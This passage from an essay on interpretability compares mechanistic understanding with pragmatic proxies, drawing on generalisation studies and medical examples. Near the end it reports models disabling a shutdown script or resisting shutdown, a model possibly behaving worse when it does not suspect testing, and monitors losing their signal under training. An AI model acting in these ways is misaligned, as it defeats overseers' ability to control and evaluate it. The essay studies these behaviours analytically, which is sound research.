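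The second premise is the most disputed. Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out explanations under which the method would still fail at the real goal. They list methods that worked where researchers first tried them but failed elsewhere, including edits that stopped working on paraphrases and probes that failed on new kinds of data. The Google DeepMind team raises the same concern with the example of a lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now". Such a detector could do very well on a benchmark but miss real strategic deception.

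The toy sentiment model shows what knowing the mechanism would add. Adding 8 to the faint copy of the sentiment raised the logit difference on the "hated" prompt by 6. A researcher who knew only this might expect an addition of 2 to raise it by 1.5. Someone who knew that the spare neuron doesn't respond to values up to 2 would correctly predict no change. The first researcher could also learn this by testing an addition of 2. Knowing the mechanism matters most when she can't run the test, because the situation is rare or dangerous or the model doesn't exist yet.

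Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, makes this case in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares an unexplained fix to changing software settings at random until a program works again. The program may break at any time, and you won't know why. Someone who understands a method is more likely to notice that it is about to fail. Gao thinks full understanding may eventually be possible, and points to recent work in which his team trained small models with very few connections. Their circuits for simple behaviours need about half a dozen attention channels and neurons, whereas the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 has 26 heads with 64 channels each. However, these are new models that the team designed to be easier to interpret.

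One commenter on Gao's essay replied that no person could hold every detail of a large model in mind. To answer even one question perfectly, a researcher would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model changes the answer, and backup components make this hard in practice.

A less ambitious goal is "debuggability". Software engineers can prove that a particular routine handles memory safely, even though they cannot prove that a web browser will never crash. Similarly, researchers would trace a failure in a language model to a mechanism, change that mechanism, and prove that the change works for every input in a limited set. The explanation could be partial, and others might be equally good, but it would have to cover untested inputs in the set. Current proof tools do not handle ordinary attention well, so this remains a goal for large models.

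### Would the mechanism have predicted the failure?

The disappointing sparse-autoencoder probes are a good case for comparing the two views. They worked on familiar data but mostly generalised no better than ordinary probes. Joshi and colleagues say this failure is predictable if one considers identifiability, because the training data never determined which features should carry over to new data. But they said this after the results were known. The Google DeepMind team also had a reason to expect success, since interpretable features should be more robust, but the test showed that this reasoning was wrong. The case supports Joshi and colleagues' warning about familiar data, but it also shows that a plausible account of a model's internals can mislead. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes detecting such failures as a significant challenge for interpretability.

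A better test would use models that agree on familiar inputs and differ on new ones. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. The training data fitted two rules. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many opening as closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires that the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones at any point when reading from the left. The last two strings in the table are of a kind the models never saw in training.

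| String | Nesting rule | Counting rule | First symbol is "(" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| (()( | Invalid | Invalid | Valid |
|)( | Invalid | Valid | Valid |
| ))(( | Invalid | Valid | Invalid |

Every model classified at least 99% of familiar strings correctly. On new strings, some models followed the nesting rule and others the counting rule. A few one-layer models classified new strings by the first symbol alone. They cannot have done this on familiar strings, where it would have given many wrong answers. The researchers suspect that these models learned the first-symbol rule early in training and later learned to suppress it, but only on familiar strings.

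Accuracy on familiar strings could not have predicted these differences, but the models' attention patterns often did. On familiar strings, some heads attended clearly more or less to positions where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones than to other positions. Models with such heads usually followed the nesting rule on new strings. Knowing whether a model had these heads improved predictions even when the researchers already knew its training settings, such as its number of layers.

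Ablations indicated that some types of these heads work against the nesting rule rather than carry it out. The effect of an ablation on familiar strings was also only weakly correlated with its effect on new ones. In a second experiment, 79 models learned to turn English statements into questions. A similar attention pattern again predicted how they would treat new sentences, but ablations did not change that behaviour.

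Looking inside the models therefore helped with prediction, but the researchers found something closer to a sign, like a falling barometer before a storm, than to a mechanism. The reliability of such a sign depends on the conditions under which people established it. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues could check theirs on hundreds of similarly trained models, which nobody can do for a large commercial model. A mechanistic study of familiar strings might have done no better for the first-symbol models because, if the researchers' suspicion is right, the part responsible for the failure had no detectable effect on those strings.

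There is more direct support for mechanisms in Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They tried to predict whether a model's answer was correct in five tasks, some of which had only a partly known mechanism. One was the question about whether a price lies between two others, with the currency changed from dollars to lira. Their most successful method works as follows:

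1. On ordinary questions that the model answers correctly, find the part of the activations that holds a key variable, such as the result of comparing the price with the limits.
2. Run the model on the new question and record both its answer and the value of that part.
3. Copy the value into runs on many ordinary questions, and check how strongly those runs now favour the answer to the new question.

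If the model worked out the variable in the usual way, the copied value should lead to the same answer regardless of the question's other details. If it leads to that answer only sometimes, the model probably reached its own answer in another way, and Huang and colleagues predict that this answer is less likely to be right.

On familiar questions, methods that used the causal variables did about as well as, or slightly better than, the model's confidence (the probability it gave to its answer). On altered questions, they did significantly better than existing methods. The copying method's average score was 13.84% higher than that of existing methods, where the score is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one.

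We would expect this pattern if knowing the mechanism matters mainly when conditions change. However, the method predicts only whether the model will be right, not which mistake it will make. It also finds the variables with distributed alignment search, which can produce false matches. Still, a single well-located variable was useful without a complete explanation, which also fits the pragmatic view.

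### Evidence in medicine

Doctors often have to decide whether to use a treatment before anyone knows how it works. In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that establishing a causal claim in the health sciences normally takes both evidence that the cause makes a difference, such as more patients recovering with a drug than without it, and evidence of a mechanism linking the cause to the effect. Each kind of evidence makes up for a weakness in the other. A difference in recovery rates might be due to chance or to some hidden difference between the groups of patients, while a real mechanism might have no overall effect because another one counteracts it.

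Defenders of the thesis usually add that it requires only evidence that a mechanism exists, and that the details can come later. Research on language models easily meets this requirement, because a researcher who changes an activation and reruns the same prompt can be certain that some chain of computation connects the change to the new output. The open question is usually whether the unmodified model uses that chain, and answering it requires some of the details.

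Critics of Russo and Williamson point to treatments that worked long before anyone could explain them. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis made the doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution. The share of mothers who died there fell from about 11.4% in 1846 to 1.3% in 1848, decades before the germ theory of disease was widely accepted. People had taken aspirin for more than 70 years before John Vane worked out in 1971 how it relieves pain. Advocates of prosaic interpretability similarly mention inoculation, which is much older than germ theory.

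Defenders reply that many of Semmelweis's colleagues rejected his claim partly because he had no convincing mechanism, so the thesis describes how doctors judge causes. That may be true, but it doesn't show that they were right to wait. Establishing a cause can require more evidence than justifying handwashing, especially when handwashing is easy and the likely benefit is large.

The critics' other main example is a mechanism that misled doctors. After a heart attack, people whose hearts produce many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these beats by blocking sodium channels in the heart, so doctors expected them to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this on patients whose extra beats had already responded to one of the drugs. The investigators reported in 1991 that, over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755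 patients who took a drug died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo (3.5%). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

Jeremy Howick, a philosopher of medicine, uses this case to argue against relying on mechanistic reasoning. The case also shows that proxies can mislead. Doctors had measured a reduction in extra beats in the same patients, but fewer extra beats did not mean fewer deaths. The mechanistic argument for the drugs was incomplete too. Cardiologists later suggested that the drugs could trigger dangerous rhythms in damaged heart muscle by slowing electrical signals. A fuller account might have raised this worry in advance, but only a trial that counted deaths could show whether the benefits outweighed the harms.

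### What different uses require

If someone wants to use a steering vector to make a chatbot more cheerful, an effect is usually enough. People can read the output, tests are easy to run, and most mistakes do little harm. The tests should use the kind of prompts the chatbot will receive and check that the vector hasn't made the answers less accurate. Results should be reported for individual prompts as well as on average, since Braun's vectors often had the opposite of the intended effect on individual questions. None of this requires knowing whether the vector is how the model itself represents cheerfulness.

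Monitoring for a known failure requires even less, because a monitor needs only a signal that reliably accompanies the failure and does not have to change anything. Joshi and colleagues describe the difference by how precisely a method has to recover a model's internal variables. A yes-or-no classifier needs them only up to an invertible linear map and a shift, because groups that a flat boundary can separate remain separable after that transformation. The recovered variables could mix sentiment with topic without harming the classifier. Steering may require keeping the dimensions of one concept together and apart from other concepts, and editing a fact may require identifying individual variables.

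A monitor can still miss failures that occur without the signal, or raise an alarm when the signal occurs without a failure. Developers therefore have to keep looking for both errors, and an idea of the mechanism can help them decide where to look. They should be especially careful if they also train the model to avoid setting off the monitor, because the training may remove the signal but leave the behaviour in place.

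Predicting behaviour in new conditions is harder. If developers can reproduce the conditions, a direct test, like the drug trial, is usually better evidence than an argument from a partial mechanism. If they cannot, they need a reason to think that whatever produced the earlier results will still operate. A variable like the ones Huang and colleagues used can provide one, and so can a sign like the attention patterns, if people have checked it in a wide range of similar models. The more the new conditions differ from the old, the stronger the reason has to be.

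Showing that a model has a particular motive or internal state is harder still, because very different states can lead to the same behaviour. Sometimes this takes a better behavioural experiment rather than a study of the model's internals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes one such case, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through maths problems and learned that it would be shut down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after being told to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation, but the model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused, because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the researchers made clear in the prompt that the shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied.

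That result counts strongly against a self-preservation drive powerful enough to override a clear instruction, but it does not rule out a weaker drive that affects the model only when its instructions conflict. The explanation may not apply to other models, since Palisade, a research organisation, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown with the clearer prompt.

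Steering is often weaker evidence about such states. The good–bad direction in the maze experiments could change a model's moves without simply measuring how good an outcome was. The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 raises a similar problem. The model may behave worse when it doesn't suspect a test, or the steering vector may contain something related to misalignment and so cause the bad behaviour itself. The Google DeepMind team thinks the second explanation is unlikely, but says researchers need to check for it. The rise to 8% is enough reason to investigate the model further under either explanation, but researchers would have to distinguish between the two explanations before claiming that the model hides how it would otherwise behave. They could apply the same steering in ordinary conversations where the model shows no sign of suspecting a test. If it behaves worse there too, the vector is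 probably doing more than removing its awareness of being tested.
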